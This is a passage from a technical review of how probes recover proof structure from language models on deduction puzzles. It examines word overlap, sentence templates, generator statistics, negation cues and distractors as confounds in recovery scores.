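Even if the model uses a match, the attention weight doesn't show what it uses the match for. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compares the name task with one about coloured objects. In both, the model detects a repeated word. The repetition helps it find the token to copy in the coloured-objects task, but marks a name not to copy in the name task. Strong attention to S7 could therefore be part of how a model rules S7 out.

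Induction heads are a related type. They find an earlier copy of the current token and attend to what came after it, which allows a model to continue a repeated passage. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, distinguish token induction heads, which copy text token by token, from concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word. They switched off each type in Llama-2-7b, a successor to the model that Hou and colleagues probed, and had it copy or convert lists of words:

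- Without the token heads, the model could no longer copy nonsense, but it could still translate words and give synonyms.
- Without the concept heads, translation and synonyms suffered, but copying did not.
- The model could copy ordinary English words without either type, presumably because the other type took over.

*France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026), a study of repeated items in "or" sentences, found that the induction heads Feucht and colleagues had identified in Llama-2-7b responded most strongly when a phrase recurred in the same form. The results were similar for two other models but less clear for a fourth, Pythia-6.9b.

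Neither study tested deduction, but they suggest that a trained model has several mechanisms for matching words before it does any reasoning. These mechanisms develop during training, so a copy of the model with random weights lacks them. Comparing a probe's score on the trained model with its score on such a copy, as Hou and colleagues do, therefore doesn't control for these mechanisms.

Repetition can also complicate experiments that change the text. In a five-day project for a training course, JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz had a model reason in writing about fictional court cases. They then deleted one sentence at a time and measured how much this changed the model's predictions for later sentences. In one case, deleting the third sentence clearly affected the predictions for the nineteenth. However, both sentences contain "The prosecution says" and "the threshold", and they suspect that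 induction heads may explain the connection better than reasoning does. They didn't test this explanation, and it concerns a handful of examples. Still, an edge drawn between those two sentences might reflect their shared wording rather than a step in the reasoning.

### When the model itself relies on overlap

A probe that marks S7 as "used" may be reading the model correctly, because the model may have selected S7 for its shared word. In *First Heuristic Then Rational*, Aoki, Kudo and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of selection in PaLM 2, Llama 2 (13 billion parameters), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used arithmetic problems instead of deduction puzzles, but the models similarly had to choose between relevant and irrelevant statements.

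In their first experiment, they added one irrelevant sentence to each of 76 GSM8K problems. In a problem about how far James runs, for example, the sentence could be about an unrelated person or about "James's mother", which shares a name with the question. They did the same with artificial problems of the form "Walter has 2 more apples than Peggy". The table shows how often the model used the irrelevant sentence at least once in its written reasoning.

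| Model | GSM8K, unrelated name | GSM8K, shared name | Artificial, unrelated name | Artificial, shared name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 18.4% | 57.9% | 10.3% | 42.3% |
| Llama 2 | 43.2% | 69.7% | 32.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.5% | 67.1% | 21.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4 | 21.1% | 35.5% | 0% | About 0% |

On GSM8K, the shared name made every model more likely to use the sentence. The effect was less consistent on the artificial problems, where the shared name made GPT-3.5 slightly less likely to use the sentence and GPT-4 almost never used either version. The GSM8K figures may all be somewhat too high, because Aoki and colleagues counted a sentence as used if its number appeared in the reasoning. Many of these numbers were half or double one from the original problem, so they could also appear in a correct solution. But this should affect both versions about equally.

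The irrelevant sentence often didn't make the answer wrong. For GPT-4, the shared name raised the number of affected GSM8K problems from 16 to 27, but the number of correct answers only fell from 65 to 64, though GPT-3.5 lost 13 of its 62 correct answers. So a model can include a statement in its written reasoning without its answer depending on it. If the same happens in a model's activations, a probe could correctly detect that the model processed S7 even though, as the gold proof shows, the answer doesn't need it.

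The second experiment tested when models rely on overlap. Here is a shortened version of one of the problems:

- Peggy has 5 apples.
- Walter has 2 more apples than Peggy.
- Judy's mother has 3 fewer apples than Peggy.
- Judy has 4 more apples than Walter.
- Question: How many apples does Judy have?

After stating that Peggy has 5 apples, a model can next use the sentence about Walter or the one about Judy's mother. Both mention Peggy, and the one about Judy's mother also shares a name with the question, but only the one about Walter leads to the answer. Aoki and colleagues' actual problems required five steps, and each step they analysed had a matching distractor. They wrote out the correct steps up to a certain point and observed which sentence the model used next. They excluded the last step because the name "Judy" alone identifies the right sentence there, just as "white" identifies S3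 in the original Erin puzzle.

The further the models were from the answer, the more often they chose the distractor, typically in more than half of the cases where they chose one of the two. PaLM 2 and GPT-4 showed this trend most clearly. Aoki and colleagues conclude that the models could look only a limited number of steps ahead, so they relied on superficial cues at the start and became more rational as they approached the goal. Another possible explanation is that the models improved partly by imitation, because each correct step that the researchers wrote out was an example of passing over one of Judy's relatives.

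These models are several generations old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. Later work suggests that reliance on superficial cues also depends on training. In their survey, Pan and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Guo and colleagues in which pretrained models made plausible-looking guesses when given distractors. After further training on the task, the models instead retrieved the intermediate items one after another.

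A similar shift might take place inside a model, from one layer to the next, which would matter for probing. Aoki and colleagues looked only at what the models wrote, so we can't tell from their results whether it does. If it does, a probe of early layers would find S7 among the model's candidate statements, and a probe of later layers would not.

### How far overlap gets a search for proofs

Programs that search for proofs provide another measure of how much information shared words contain. In *Natural Language Deduction through Search over Statement Compositions*, Bostrom, Sprague and colleagues (2022) built a system that picks two statements from a pool, has a language model write what follows from them and adds the result to the pool. It repeats this until it reaches the goal or has taken 20 steps. They tested it on EntailmentBank, a set of elementary science explanations, with several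 rules for choosing the next pair. The table shows how often the system reached a valid goal, first with only the premises of the gold proof and then with distractors that brought the total to 25.

| How the system chose the next pair | Gold premises only | With distractors |
|---|---|---|
| In order, with no ranking | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| Words the two statements share | 19.4% | 1.8% |
| The same, plus words shared with the goal | 31.7% | 26.5% |
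| Trained classifier | 28.2% | 7.9% |
| Trained classifier that sees the goal | 45.0% | 47.4% |

Ranking pairs of statements only by the words they share was worse than not ranking them at all, perhaps because very similar statements add little to each other. When there were distractors, including overlap with the goal raised the success rate from 1.8% to 26.5%, though the classifier that sees the goal still did much better. So overlap with the goal is a strong cue even in fairly natural text, but it doesn't capture everything that makes a statement useful.

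Overlap works even better on ProofWriter. In *LogicTree* (He and Roy, 2025), GPT-4o carries out the individual inferences while a simple program chooses what to try first. The program starts with facts about the subject of the query, giving priority to those that overlap with many rules, and discards facts that overlap with none. It also gives priority to rules that overlap with the query. On the seven statements about Erin, it should begin with S1 and discard S7, since no rule mentions "blue".

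With facts and rules in random order, GPT-4o needed an average of 47.0 steps on ProofWriter. It needed 30.6 with a language model's ranking and 23.5 with the overlap ranking. The share of correct proofs rose from 91.7% without ranking to 97.0% with the overlap ranking. The overlap ranking also cut the number of steps from 17.8 to 9.5 on ParaRules, the part of RuleTaker that people paraphrased, so overlap still helped when the theories were reworded.

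Shared words alone therefore halved the search on the dataset that Hou and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues used for probing. But 23.5 steps is still several times the length of a typical ProofWriter proof, and GPT-4o had to work out at each step whether anything followed.

### Making overlap less informative

The most direct remedy is to add distractors that overlap with the query as much as the proof does. S6 and S7 do this, since S7 mentions Erin, like S1, and S6 concludes "white", like S3. With them included, the proof uses two of the four statements that overlap with the query and one of the three that don't (S2, S4 and S5). If we drop S5, the proof uses half of each group, and overlap with the query no longer helps to predict which statements the proof uses.

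A longer search through shared words would still do better than chance, because S6 and S7 are dead ends. We could remove this advantage by putting S5 back in the theory and adding "If someone is blue then they are green" and "If someone is kind then they are round". Shared words would then connect all nine statements, so following every link would give a precision of only 1/3. The query would still have only one proof.

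Such decoys can't fully resemble the proof, because a chain of distractors that led from Erin to "white" would be a second proof. One link must always be missing, and noticing the gap takes directed matching, which is what the puzzle should test.

Matched distractors make theories longer and harder, and a solver has to check that no distractor has accidentally created a new proof. Names and properties should also occur equally often, so that a probe cannot use their frequency as a cue. Aoki and colleagues added further irrelevant sentences to their second experiment for this reason. Their first experiment also suggests that overlapping distractors can change what a model does. A lower recovery score on the new puzzles might therefore mean that the probe had been relying on overlap, or that the model is now making more mistakes. Reporting the model's accuracy alongside the score helps distinguish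 these explanations.

With invented words, as in PrOntoQA's fictional puzzles, a model can't link "cold" and "white" through their shared association with snow. But if "wumpus" replaces "cold" in both S1 and S2, the two statements overlap as much as before. The results of Feucht and colleagues suggest that invented words might even make a model rely more on token-by-token matching, since it can't use their meaning instead. This is an extrapolation, because their nonsense text consisted of random tokens and the task was copying.

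Invented words can also make a task much harder. Juran and colleagues cite Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about stacking blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld, which renames everything but keeps the structure identical. Models from before o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, solved up to 62.6% of the original problems but under 5% of the renamed ones. Newer models may do better on the renamed problems.

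Using synonyms reduces exact overlap. S1 could become "Erin is chilly" and S3 "If someone is coarse then they are white", while S2 still has "cold" and "rough". A program that starts from the query and matches exact words would then find S1 and S3 but not S2. Zhong and colleagues' bag-of-words baseline would have the same problem, but a language model might not, because it represents synonyms similarly and may have concept induction heads that match them. A probe could then beat the baseline by picking up similar meanings. A fairer baseline would also compare words by meaning, for instance by using vectors that place synonyms close together.

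Synonyms also invalidate the gold proof. Under ProofWriter's strict logic, being chilly doesn't make Erin cold, so the query has no proof and its closed-world label would be "false", though most readers would say the query is true. A researcher could fix this by adding "If someone is chilly then they are cold" to the theory, and a similar rule for "rough" and "coarse". But those rules would add two steps to the proof and restore the chain of shared words that the synonyms had broken.

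## What do sentence templates and generator statistics give away?

Synonyms change the words of a puzzle but not its sentence patterns. "Erin is chilly" is still a short sentence about one person, and "If someone is coarse then they are white" is still a conditional. RuleTaker and ProofWriter use only a few such patterns, and a program decides how many facts, rules and conditions each puzzle contains. These patterns and counts often correlate with the shape of the proof or with the correct label, so a probe or a model can use them to predict either one without following any inferences.

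### When height is only grammar

In the one-step proofs that Hou and colleagues used for their height task, every statement at height 0 is a fact and every statement at height 1 is a rule. Their released code, *MechanisticProbe* (2023), reads stored proofs the same way, with an edge from each fact to the rule that uses it.

Because the English is templated, a program that searched for "if", "people" and a few similar words would get every height right, however many distractors the theory contained. When the theory had more than two statements, the probe's height scores for the four-example LLaMA were a little below 100, slightly worse than the word search would achieve.

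This criticism is an inference from the task's design. Hou and colleagues did not compare their probe with a classifier that sees only the text, and their results don't show that the probe relied on grammar. But searching the text for the word "if" can score higher than the probe, so the probe's score is not evidence that the model combined the fact with the rule.

Trained LLaMA scores much higher than an untrained copy on theories with four or more statements, where the untrained copy scores between 44 and 55, about chance. This gap doesn't settle whether the trained model's score reflects reasoning. When the theory has only two statements, the untrained copy scores 100, as the trained model does, so something other than reasoning must separate the fact from the rule. The most likely candidates are position and length, which vary little in a theory of one fact and one rule.

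A probe may score higher on a trained network than on an untrained copy only because the trained network has learned English. The untrained network has not learned that "if" introduces a condition. It represents the word with random numbers, as it does every other token, so its attention is unlikely to treat rules differently from facts. A trained network distinguishes conditionals from plain statements in any text, and its attention can show the difference whether or not it is solving the puzzle. The cue is in the prompt for both networks, but only the trained one passes it on to the probe, so subtracting the untrained copy's score does not remove the cue's effect.

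Longer proofs would make the test harder to pass on grammar alone. In the two-step Erin puzzle, S1 is at height 0, S2 at height 1 and S3 at height 2. Grammar identifies S1 but can't distinguish S2 from S3, because both are rules. A probe that recognised rules and guessed at random between them would have an F1 of 100 for height 0 and 50 for each of the other heights, for a macro-F1 of 67. A score well above 67 would require information beyond grammar, although the word "white" in the query could still mark S3 as the last rule. Hou and colleagues excluded deeper proofs, which removed the puzzles in which grammar doesn't determine height.

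### Position, length and recurring ingredients

Position can give away a whole proof. If a researcher always uses PrOntoQA with its sentences in proof order, or always in reverse, a probe can put the steps in order from their positions alone. The number task that Hou and colleagues gave GPT-2 avoids this problem because they generated the lists at random. A number's place in the list is unrelated to its rank, so position can't help a probe find the third-smallest number.

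Length is a weaker cue. The fact "Erin is cold" has three words, and the rule "If someone is cold then they are rough" has eight. Hou and colleagues average attention over the tokens of a statement, so a rule doesn't get a higher value just because it is longer. However, an average over many tokens tends to vary less than an average over few, and a nearest-neighbours classifier could use that difference.

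Zhong and colleagues probe hidden states only for statements of one form, such as "Fiona is green", so grammar doesn't help the probes. But when they append a given fact to the theory, it repeats a sentence already there, whereas a derived conclusion doesn't. A probe can therefore separate facts from conclusions just by recognising repeated sentences. This helps to find where a proof starts, since proofs start from a fact, but not to order the later steps.

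ProofWriter's generator also reuses the same combinations of rule types. For each of 300 sampled depth-5 queries, Juran and colleagues recorded which kinds of rule every proof requires, counting repeats but ignoring order. They found only 42 different combinations, an average of about seven queries per combination. A probe trained on thousands of these puzzles will be tested on combinations that were also in its training data, so it can learn what is common in the dataset instead of what the model did.

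The 42 combinations don't include how the steps connect, so there may be many more distinct proof graphs. But the connections are predictable too. In the proofs that Zhong and colleagues used, the order of the statements is enough to reconstruct most of the graph.

### One logic, two generators

Generator statistics can also reveal the label, and the model itself may then use them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied this in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* with SimpleLogic, a set of puzzles like RuleTaker's but without negation. Each puzzle states some facts about Alice and up to 120 rules with one to three conditions. The wording never varies, and a query is true if the facts and rules prove it and false otherwise.

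Zhang and colleagues trained BERT, a small Google language model from 2018, to label the queries. BERT can answer them all by reasoning. To show this, they set its weights by hand so that the first layer parses the text and each later layer applies the rules once. This version made no mistakes on puzzles up to depth 10, and those in the experiment only went up to depth 6.

The training puzzles came from two generators:

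- **Rule-Priority (RP)** picks facts and rules at random and then works out the label.
- **Label-Priority (LP)** first decides which properties Alice has and then picks facts and rules that agree. If she is to be rough but not green, LP can't include the rule that rough people are green.

Both generators can produce any puzzle in SimpleLogic, but a given puzzle may be more likely to come from one than from the other. Zhang and colleagues drew 560,000 puzzles from each, with equal numbers at each depth. The table shows BERT's accuracy in percent.

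| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP | RP | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| RP | LP | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| LP | LP | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| LP | RP | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| RP and LP | Variant of LP | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

BERT's accuracy fell to little better than chance on deep puzzles from the generator it wasn't trained on. The logic is the same in every row, so a model that had learned to apply rules should do about equally well on puzzles from either generator. Training on both didn't solve the problem. Accuracy collapsed again when Zhang and colleagues changed LP slightly, so that queries tended to have more alternative proofs.

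### Why more rules mean more true answers

Adding a rule to a theory can create a new proof but can't destroy an existing one, a property of logic called monotonicity. A randomly chosen query is therefore more likely to be true when the theory has more rules. In RP, about half of the queries are true when the theory has 38 rules and 92.7% are true when it has 80, so a model could beat chance just by counting rules.

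Other statistics work similarly. More facts also make a query more likely to be true, while longer rules make it less likely, because every condition has to hold before a rule applies. Zhang and colleagues measure rule length with a branching factor:

(number of facts + total number of properties in the rules) / (number of facts + number of rules).

The five-statement Erin theory has two facts with one property each and three rules with two properties each, so its branching factor is (2 + 6) / 5 = 1.6.

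ProofWriter's answers are harder to guess by counting rules. Its closed-world theories with negation are non-monotonic, so adding a fact can make a true query false. Each theory also has about 20 queries, some true and some false, so the number of rules should reveal little about the answer to any one query.

To test whether BERT used the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues made a version of RP in which true and false answers were equally common at each number of rules up to 80. At depth 6, BERT trained on the original RP scored 95.5% on RP and 88.3% on the balanced puzzles. They argue that only reliance on the number of rules can explain this fall of 7.2 points. That claim is a little too strong because the balanced puzzles may also be harder. Even BERT trained on them scored 2.6 points lower there than on RP. If difficulty explains those 2.6 points, reliance on the number of rules could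 still explain the rest, which is more than half of the fall. Balanced training also raised accuracy on depth-6 LP puzzles from 57.3% to 68.1%, but BERT was still far from solving them.

Removing one statistic was expensive. Zhang and colleagues had to generate ten times as many puzzles as they kept, and extending the balance to 110 rules would have taken over 100 times as many. Suppose that a share *p* of the puzzles with some combination of statistics have the more common label. To end up with a balanced set of the original size, one has to start with at least

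*k* = 1 / (2 × (1 − *p*))

times as many puzzles. The closer *p* is to 1, the larger *k* becomes, and combining statistics pushes *p* towards 1:

| Puzzles in RP | Share that are true | Times as many puzzles needed |
|---|---|---|
| With 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 |
| Also with a branching factor of 2.65 to 2.75 | 97.5% | 20.0 |
| Also with 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all such features together is infeasible, because there are countless possible ones and some may be too complex for people to identify. The argument that removal takes too much sampling is convincing for anyone who samples puzzles at random and throws the surplus away, but a generator that builds puzzles in pairs can do better. For example, swapping the conclusions of S2 and S5 in the Erin theory makes cold people green and kind people rough. Erin is now only cold and green, so "Erin is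 white" is false. Every word still occurs as often as before, and the numbers of facts, rules and conditions haven't changed, so no count of words or statements can separate the two theories. To tell them apart, a model has to detect which property leads to which, and that is close to the deduction the puzzle is meant to test.

### Does training on proofs prevent shortcuts?

In *Reasoning in Transformers*, Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024) repeated the BERT experiment and then trained models to write proofs for the same puzzles. They used BART, a text-generating model of about BERT's size, in two ways. One version wrote the whole proof and then the label. The other only chose the next rule to apply, and a conventional program checked that the rule applied, added its conclusion to the facts and returned the updated puzzle to BART. The table shows percentage accuracy over all depths.

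| Trained on | Tested on | BERT, label only | BART, whole proof | BART, one step at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP | RP | 98.5 | 84.5 | 99.99 |
| RP | LP | 84.7 | 75.2 | 99.99 |
| LP | LP | 98.6 | 93.9 | 99.98 |
| LP | RP | 75.0 | 80.6 | 99.87 |

The model that wrote whole proofs still used shortcuts. The version trained on LP increasingly answered "false" on deeper puzzles, apparently because false queries make up a larger share of the data at greater depths. The same imbalance may be why BERT's accuracy in the LP-to-RP row of the earlier table rises again after depth 2. Training the whole-proof model on the balanced version of RP instead of the original raised its accuracy on LP from 75.2% to 83.2%, which suggests that the version trained on the original had been counting rules too. The comparison is imperfect because this model also struggled on puzzles from its own generator and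 may simply have found the task difficult.

The stepwise version almost never failed, but its task is much narrower. It only has to find a rule whose conditions are all among the listed facts, and the number of rules doesn't help with that. The checking program does the rest, including keeping track of what has been proved. Their combined success therefore doesn't show that BART could work through a six-step proof within its own layers. A researcher who probed BART at one of these steps should expect to find at most the next rule.

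### The word "not" in ProofWriter

ProofWriter also has a label cue, which is negation in the query. Juran and colleagues found that among 400 test queries labelled true or false, 96% of the false ones contained a negation, compared with 7% of the true ones. Answering "false" to every negated query and "true" to the rest is right 94.5% of the time.

Yet Li, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Logical Negation Augmenting and Debiasing for Prompt-based Methods*, found almost no such imbalance in RuleTaker, the dataset that ProofWriter extends. Among its depth-0 queries with "not", 51.2% are true and 48.8% false. The way queries are generated probably explains the difference. If "Charlie is quiet" can be proved, the query "Charlie is not quiet" is false. If "Dave is quiet" cannot be proved, a closed-world dataset labels "Dave is not quiet" true. The two patterns cancel out when the dataset contains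 both kinds of query. In the open-world version, queries without a proof are labelled unknown, so "not" signals "false" among the remaining queries, except where a theory proves a negative conclusion, for instance through a rule that kind people are not rough.

A researcher who probes for proof structure and needs a gold proof for every query will drop the queries that have none. In the closed-world data, those queries keep the word "not" from predicting the label, so dropping them can turn "not" into a strong cue.

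A model may treat "not" as a sign that a query is false even if its training data is balanced. Li and colleagues gave RuleTaker queries to RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, without training it on the dataset. It labelled 64.6% of the depth-0 queries containing "not" as false and 61.3% of the others as true. Juran and colleagues found something similar when they trained small Qwen3 models on other logic puzzles. Balancing negation in one of the training sets barely changed accuracy on ProofWriter, which was 93.0% with balancing and 93.5% without. The habit may come from ordinary text, where "not" often signals disagreement.

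### What a label cue does to a test of proof structure

A model could label "Erin is not white" as false because it contains "not". The answer would be right, but the model would never have derived "Erin is rough", so its activations would contain no proof to read. A probe might still find S1, S2 and S3 through shared words and sort them by grammar, which would give the researcher a high recovery score for a proof that the model never carried out. If the probe failed, the researcher might blame the method, since the model seemed to have solved the puzzle.

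Restricting the test to puzzles the model answers correctly doesn't help much, because the cue usually gives the correct answer too. High accuracy offers only limited reassurance, since the cue misleads on just 22 of the 400 sampled queries, and a model could get half of those wrong and still score 97%. The copy of LLaMA that Hou and colleagues trained on ProofWriter scored 100%, so it can't have relied on "not" alone. But its test puzzles came from the same generator as its training puzzles, and BERT also scored almost perfectly under those conditions.

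Label cues can even create an apparent effect of proof structure. Juran and colleagues trained one copy of a small Qwen3 model on puzzles with many mandatory steps and another on puzzles with few. The first copy seemed to learn more, scoring 11 percentage points higher on one outside test. Then they noticed that longer proofs in their data more often ended in a negated contradiction, which made "not" a better guide to the label in the first training set. After they balanced negation in both sets, they no longer detected a difference on any test.

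A simple precaution is to report recovery scores separately for queries where the cue gives the right label and queries where it doesn't. If the model answers the second group correctly, it must be using something other than the cue, possibly a proof. But only 22 in 400 queries fall in that group, so a researcher would have to search a large part of ProofWriter to find enough of them.

Another option is to keep the queries without proofs when training or testing the model and leave them out only when scoring the probe. One can also ask each query in both its plain and negated forms. "Erin is white" and "Erin is not white" have the same gold proof and opposite labels, so a probe that reads the proof should return the same graph for both. Li and colleagues use such pairs to correct the model's answers. They add the probability of "true" for a query to the probability of "false" for its negation,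 so a bias towards "false" after "not" no longer favours only one label.

### Shuffling, rewording and new proof shapes

Shuffling the sentences takes little effort and removes the link between position and proof order. It can make the puzzle harder for the model, as InstructGPT's failures on reversed PrOntoQA puzzles suggest. It also affects where the hidden states can reflect the proof. Models like LLaMA process text from left to right, so the hidden states over a sentence reflect only that sentence and what came before it. If S3 comes first, its hidden states can't contain information about S1 or S2. Attention from a query at the end of the prompt can still reach all three sentences, whatever their order.

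Paraphrasing weakens the link between height and grammar but can't remove it. "Erin is cold" could become a longer sentence, and "If someone is cold then they are rough" could become "Cold people tend to be rough". The first would still be about a particular person and the second about people in general, because that is what makes them a fact and a rule. Using longer proofs and scoring only the order of the rules would work better for the height task.

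New wording can also change how a model interprets the logic. FLD×2 phrases many of its general rules with words like "something", and models often take these as claims about a particular thing. Juran and colleagues replaced this wording with "everything" or a similar term in 161 problems, keeping the formulas the same. The accuracy of gpt-oss-120b rose from 59% to 66%, a borderline significant effect. A recovery score that changes after paraphrasing may therefore reflect a change in the model's behaviour rather than the loss of a cue.

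Holding out proof shapes means training the probe on some kinds of proof and testing it on others, so that it can't succeed by memorizing common combinations. ProofWriter has only 42 combinations at depth 5, which limits its use for this test. Juran and colleagues built a generator that offers more variety. They group proofs by label, the length of the longest chain of mandatory steps, and how often separate chains join. Their generator covered all 140 of these groups in each of five logics, while ordinary generation reached between 78 and 88.

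A good score on held-out shapes is evidence only about those shapes. BERT trained on puzzles from two generators and still failed on a small variation of one of the generators, and a probe may be just as sensitive to details that nobody varied.

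## How do distractors change a recovery score?

Hou and colleagues varied how many statements their puzzles contained, and all the extra statements were distractors. With 24 statements instead of 4, the four-example LLaMA's rescaled selection score fell from 44.83 to 9.39, while its accuracy fell only from 95% to 86%. The drop in the selection score could come from the model, the probe or the way the score is calculated. It also depends on the kind of distractor, since some are much easier to rule out than others.

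### Five kinds of distractor

The proof that Erin is white needs S1 (Erin is cold), S2 (cold people are rough) and S3 (rough people are white). You can add any one of the sentences in this table, or all five, to the theory without creating a second proof.

| Kind of distractor | Added sentence | Method that would wrongly select it |
|---|---|---|
| Unconnected statement | Dave is tall. | Selecting every statement |
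| Statement with the query's name or property | Erin is blue. | Selecting whatever shares a word with the query |
| Dead-end chain | If someone is rough then they are young. | Selecting every rule that applies to Erin |
| Parallel chain for someone else | Bob is cold. | Matching facts to rules without checking whom the facts are about |
| Near miss | If someone is rough and round then they are white. | Working backwards from "white" without checking every condition |

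"Bob is cold" is enough to start a parallel chain because S2 and S3 apply to Bob too, making him rough and then white. The near miss fails because nothing makes Erin round. Juran and colleagues' generator can add near misses on request, as well as derivations irrelevant to the query. *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) instead sorts irrelevant text by content, for example into encyclopedic facts and logic-like statements such as "All dresses are clothes". These categories help test what disrupts a model, but they don't identify which shortcut a distractor would expose.

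Dead ends and parallel chains can also lower the score of a probe that reads the model correctly. A model that applies every rule it can will derive "Erin is young" and "Bob is white" as well as the answer. If the probe detects these extra statements, they count as errors because they are not in the gold proof.

Distractors can lower the precision of even a perfect reading. One PrOntoQA puzzle from Saparov and He has 18 sentences about invented categories, and the query is whether Alex is hot. The gold proof uses 6 of the sentences. Another 7, such as "Impuses are brown", also apply to Alex but aren't needed for the proof. A model that derived everything it could about Alex would use all 13, so a perfect reading of that model would have a precision of only 6/13, or 46%, measured against the gold proof.

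Models do follow dead ends, at least in their written reasoning. On this puzzle, InstructGPT correctly worked out that Alex is a dumpus and then needed the rule "Every dumpus is not hot". It used "Dumpuses are vumpuses" instead, continued to the end of the chain, made up a rule and gave the wrong answer. Saparov and He found that the first error in InstructGPT's failed proofs was most often a valid step in an unhelpful direction. The longer the model stayed off the gold proof, the less likely it was to return.

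### How the score can change when the probe does not

Suppose a theory consists of S1, S2, S3, "Erin is blue" and the near miss, and a probe marks all five as used. Its accuracy is 3/5, or 60%. Adding 15 unconnected statements, all of which the probe correctly rejects, raises its accuracy to 18/20, or 90%, and its macro-F1 from 0.38 to 0.84, even though it still gets both difficult distractors wrong. The F1 for used statements stays at 0.75 because it ignores correct rejections. A classifier that rejected all 20 statements would have an accuracy of 85% without finding any of the proof.

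Adding distractors that are as hard as the existing ones has a different effect. Suppose a probe always finds 80% of the used statements and wrongly marks 20% of the distractors. If *u* is the share of the theory's statements that the proof uses, then

precision = 0.8*u* / (0.8*u* + 0.2(1 − *u*)).

For one-step proofs that use two statements, the expected results are:

| Statements in the theory | Share used | Accuracy | Precision | F1 for used statements | Macro-F1 |
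|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 80% | 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 25% | 80% | 57% | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| 16 | 12.5% | 80% | 36% | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 24 | 8.3% | 80% | 27% | 0.40 | 0.64 |

The probe judges individual statements equally well in every row. Its F1 for used statements halves only because, with more distractors present, it wrongly marks more of them as used.

Recovery scores are hard to compare across datasets because the share of distractors varies. Juran and colleagues report that distractors make up about three quarters of the text in FLD×2. They make up 85–90% of ProofWriter's facts and about 38% of the premises in the corrected FOLIO. Selecting everything would give an F1 of roughly 0.2 on ProofWriter's facts, 0.4 on FLD×2 and 0.77 on FOLIO. A probe with an F1 of 0.7 would therefore be far above this baseline on ProofWriter but below it on FOLIO.

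### Why did LLaMA's selection score fall?

The same arithmetic explains part of the fall that Hou and colleagues found. If we rescale the macro-F1 values in the last table with the untrained LLaMA's scores, the result falls from 47 with 4 statements to 30 with 24. That is a drop of 17 points with no change in the probe, compared with the 35 points they observed. The exact figure depends on the error rates we assume, but subtracting the untrained copy's score doesn't remove the effect of the number of distractors.

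The classifier probably explains some of the rest. When only 2 statements in 24 are in the proof, most of a statement's nearest neighbours in the training data will be distractors unless the used statements look very distinctive. A classifier that labelled every statement "unused" would get a macro-F1 of 47.4 with 20 statements and 47.8 with 24, assuming two are used. The probe scores 47.4 and 48.4 on the untrained copy, so it seems to label almost no statements there as used. On the four-example LLaMA it scores only a little higher, at about 53 in both cases.

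Another possibility is that LLaMA's attention really does become more diffuse. The attention weights from each token add up to 1, so each statement in a longer theory gets less attention on average. But averaging over heads may hide a head that is still selective.

The model might also reach the answer by a route that attention from the query doesn't show. If S2 comes after S1, attention in an early layer can copy the needed information from S1 into the tokens of S2, so the query may only have to attend to S2. Or the model may answer from a cue such as "not" without using the proof.

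The LLaMA that Hou and colleagues trained on ProofWriter had 100% accuracy at every theory size, yet its selection score fell from 48.14 to 17.33, so wrong answers can't explain the fall. Hou and colleagues take the steeper fall in the four-example model's score as a sign that its reasoning is less robust. The trained model's result undermines that interpretation, because its score fell almost as much (31 points, compared with 35) without the model making any more mistakes.

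The score's arithmetic and a weak probe seem to be the most likely causes of a low score, since both would lower it even if the model reasoned perfectly. Researchers could test this by probing each attention head separately, with a classifier that corrects for how few statements are used. If the score stayed low, it would be more plausible that the model reaches the answer by a route other than the known proof.

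There is some evidence from written reasoning that distractors can reduce the accuracy of a model's steps faster than that of its answers. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) added between 1 and 15 irrelevant statements to maths problems. On problems that need five steps, the step accuracy of xAI's Grok-3-Beta fell from 43% to 19%. Across the models tested, final-answer accuracy was less sensitive to the distractors.

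### The sentence that PrOntoQA adds

Without the right distractor, a model may not need a proof to answer correctly. Saparov and He found that InstructGPT could predict PrOntoQA's labels almost perfectly when the puzzles had no distractors, because the queried property appeared in exactly one rule. To decide whether Sally the cat is a vertebrate, a model could find the rule that ends in "a vertebrate" and check whether it contains "not". It could ignore everything else, including whether the rule is about cats.

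They removed this cue by adding one sentence with the opposite ending. If the theory contains "Every mammal is a vertebrate", the added sentence might be "Every insect is not a vertebrate". It goes in a random position and is about a category unrelated to the others. Both possible answers are now in the text, so a model has to work out which rule applies to Sally.

A weaker cue remains because the new category, "insect", appears only in the distractor, while "mammal" also appears in other sentences. A program could discard the rule whose category appears only once and read the label from the other rule. This shortcut works on both of the full fictional puzzles that Saparov and He print. InstructGPT evidently didn't rely on it, since its accuracy fell to chance on the hardest puzzles, but a model trained on thousands of such puzzles might. Giving the insects a chain of their own, with sentences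 such as "Every beetle is an insect", would remove the cue.

McGinness and Baumgartner (2024), in *Steamroller Problems*, measured how much distractors affected two later OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. In December 2023, they gave the models PrOntoQA puzzles with false ontologies and didn't ask for written reasoning. Each figure below is based on about 100 puzzles.

| Model | Distractors | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops |
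|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | No | 76% | 79% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Yes | 53% | 52% | 41% |
| GPT-4 | No | 96% | 97% | 99% |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 94% | 85% | 71% |

The overall averages they report are 69% without distractors and 49% with them for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 97% and 83% for GPT-4. The averages without distractors also include puzzles with four and five hops, so the figures by hop are a fairer comparison. (The 69% is also hard to reconcile with the figures by hop, which average 78%.)

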